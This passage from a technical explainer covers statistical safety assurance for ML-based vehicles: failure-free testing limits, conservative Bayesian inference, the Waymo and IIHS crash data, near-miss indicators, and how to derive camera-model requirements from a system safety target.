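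A wider operating domain breaks the third assumption, that conditions stay the same. Clean demands in dry daylight put no limit on misses in rain at dusk. If 299 of them support a limit of 1% in daylight, and 20% of encounters in the new domain happen in rain at dusk, the strict limit for the whole domain is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208.

Nobody expects the model to miss everyone in the rain, but the daylight trial can't rule it out.

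Finally, the limit assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a driver brakes just before the model would have missed a person, the stop is recorded as correct. If such corrections hide nine out of ten failures, 299 demands with no recorded failures support a limit of 10% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

Automatic interventions cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their simulation. Salako and Muhammad also found that logs that count failures without separating misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to interpret them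 cautiously. The truck's team should therefore log misses and false alarms separately.

### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually start a trial with test results, design reviews and experience with similar equipment. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine this evidence with operating experience. The assessor describes their beliefs about the failure probability as a distribution, the "prior", and updates it with the trial results. But a prior has to assign a probability to every possible value, and when the trial contains few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor more or less made up.

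Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. After *n* failure-free demands, the confidence that the failure probability is below *p* (a weaker target than ε) is at least

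C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The least favourable prior puts the optimistic share of belief at ε, the worst value it allows, and the rest just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to expose. For an invented goal of ε = 0.001 and a target of p = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in p below 0.01 |
| --- | --- |
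| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the number of demands needed by nearly three-quarters from the classical test's 299, but weak prior confidence does not reduce it. The comparison with the classical test is rough because confidence has a different meaning in each approach.

The saving depends entirely on where the 80% or 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Engineers may be able to answer this for a speed limiter or a laser scanner. Systems like the camera model have hardly any such history, so a team that enters 90% is mostly assuming what it set out to show.

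#### Carrying evidence to new conditions

CBI can also give partial credit for experience in different conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving. They use this difference to support 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The target is a summer failure probability below one in 1,000.

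With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, and more winter driving adds little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. A team should recalculate before relying on that estimate, because the short paper omits the proof and its starting figure is higher than the 0.827 that the formula above gives for 200 scenarios alone.

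Even at face value, old evidence counts for roughly an eighth as much as new evidence, and only when the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones. The truck's team can't assume that, because stage 4 adds rain and dusk, which are harder than stage 3's dry daylight.

#### Building confidence from past safe operation

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini use "confidence bootstrapping" to mean justifying each wider deployment by the safe operation so far. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that they regard the practice as inevitable and offer a CBI-based method for limiting the risk. Salako and Muhammad say the method ties each stage of deployment to a lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period, the "confidence horizon".

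A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why confidence can be higher over a short horizon. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the truck's conventional speed limiter has no dangerous design fault, and assumes nothing about how often a fault would cause failures if there is one. Before any operation, the assessor can guarantee only a 90% chance that the next 1,000 demands will be free of such failures. After 1,000 clean demands, the worst-case chance rises to 97.4% for the next 1,000 and 99.6% for the next 100. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared already, and one that rarely causes them is unlikely to appear in the next 100 demands. Over an unlimited future, the guarantee falls back to 90%, because even a fault that very rarely causes failures will eventually cause one.

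### The evidence from driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the failure-free test to self-driving cars. Human drivers in America caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the report. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, it would have to drive

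3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to cover the distances involved, so test driving alone could not establish safety before launch.

Driving 275 million miles is now feasible. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its pace was more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company post from that month (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, its total would have passed 275 million miles in July.

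Reaching this total isn't enough to pass Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires zero deaths in a system that stays the same. Waymo combines miles from many software releases. It doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its comparisons also cover only surface streets, whereas the American death rate includes freeways. Showing that a system is much safer than people would take far more miles. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile, which would take 30 billion miles without a fatal event, or more than 140 years at Waymo's pace in June.

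Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer causing any injury. The 95% figure means about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and publishes the data for others to check.

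The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached the same conclusion with a smaller effect. The institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes counted. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

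Results for a single city can look stronger than they are. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had had no serious crashes in Atlanta, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time (e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30). By June, the expected number for human drivers had grown to about 1.9 and Waymo's table listed a 100% reduction, but a fleet no better than human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

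These comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's service has caused fewer injuries than average human driving on the city streets where it operates. They don't establish how the next software release will perform or how the cars would handle snow, which is rare in the cities studied. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo uses a safety case before each release to argue that its cars are "safe enough". It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process worked, not as proof of the claim.

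### Near misses and other leading indicators

Leading indicators are events that become more frequent before accidents do. For the truck, a useful one is a close stop, in which the truck stops less than a metre from a person. Suppose there are four close stops in one month and 12 in the next, with the same number of encounters. If nothing had changed, an increase at least that large would happen less than 4% of the time. The team would have good reason to investigate, even though there were no collisions in either month.

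Turning near misses into an accident rate is harder. The team would need to know how many close stops occur per collision, and that this ratio stays constant. A dirty lens might delay detection and cause both close stops and collisions, but if the model never detects a worker in a dark coat, no close stops would warn of a collision. The near-miss count can also rise because drivers have become better at reporting.

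Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car, have the same weakness. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found that the models could help with planning tests. The 2020 paper on operational testing, which Zhao and Robu co-wrote, argues against basing safety decisions on such trends. Drivers may take over less often because the car has improved, because it is on easier roads, or because they have stopped paying attention.

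Some recent methods combine these signals with other evidence. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a way to estimate a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, so that miles driven in easy situations don't hide poor performance in difficult ones. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to update confidence in the safety argument while the system runs. It uses subjective logic, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. These methods make an assessor's reasoning easier to inspect, but the team still has to justify how much weight it gives a near miss.

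### From model performance to system safety

A team that cannot wait for accident data can instead derive the required model performance from the system's safety target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the crew.

The crew is expected to see the signs anyway, so the safety assessment rates a missing warning as minor. It allows the ML component to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system collects 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has an independent miss probability *q*, the chance of failure is

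Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. Pai finds that *q* can be as high as about 0.124 and sets the requirement at 0.1. At that level the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted value. A fairly ordinary detector thus appears to be enough for a much stricter system target.

Consecutive images aren't independent, however. In the extreme case, the model misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and detects the others in every image. It meets the requirement of 0.1 per image, but the system fails on 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Pai recognises the dependence and argues that the formula is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying that the system meets them.

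Engineers therefore have to test the whole system on realistic image sequences. Under the failure-free test, they need about 15,000 separate approaches to signs without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai separately calculates that they need at least 26,393 independent images to limit the gap between the model's measured and true error rates. Tests of this size are possible, but the target is for a backup to an alert crew, and an automatic brake that people rely on would need a stricter target. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic.

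Even so, the method gives developers a reason to choose 0.1 rather than accept whatever accuracy their model reaches, and the committee drafting ED-324 has drawn on parts of it. The truck's team could use the method to decide how many frames the model must get right, then record during the limited deployment whether the model repeatedly misses the same people.

### Choosing the size of the next step

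After *n* demands without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. If the next stage also has *n* demands under the same conditions, a failure probability at that limit would produce about three failures on average. The team can use this to decide how far to expand. For example, after 480 encounters without a miss in stage 3, it could run three trucks on the same route in dry daylight for four weeks, which would give about 480 more. It would first have to show that three misses would be tolerable at 8 km/h, with a driver whose attention it has checked. If it can't, the step is too large.

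Completing trial stages without a dangerous failure seldom provides enough evidence to claim high integrity. In the six months of stage 4, six trucks would drive a combined 6,000 hours at most. If no dangerous failures occurred, that would support an upper limit of one dangerous failure per 2,000 hours, which is 50 times the maximum rate for SIL 1. If the site needs SIL 1, most of the evidence has to come from conventional equipment such as the scanner. A record without dangerous failures could justify renewing permission for another six months under the same restrictions, but not removing the speed limiter.
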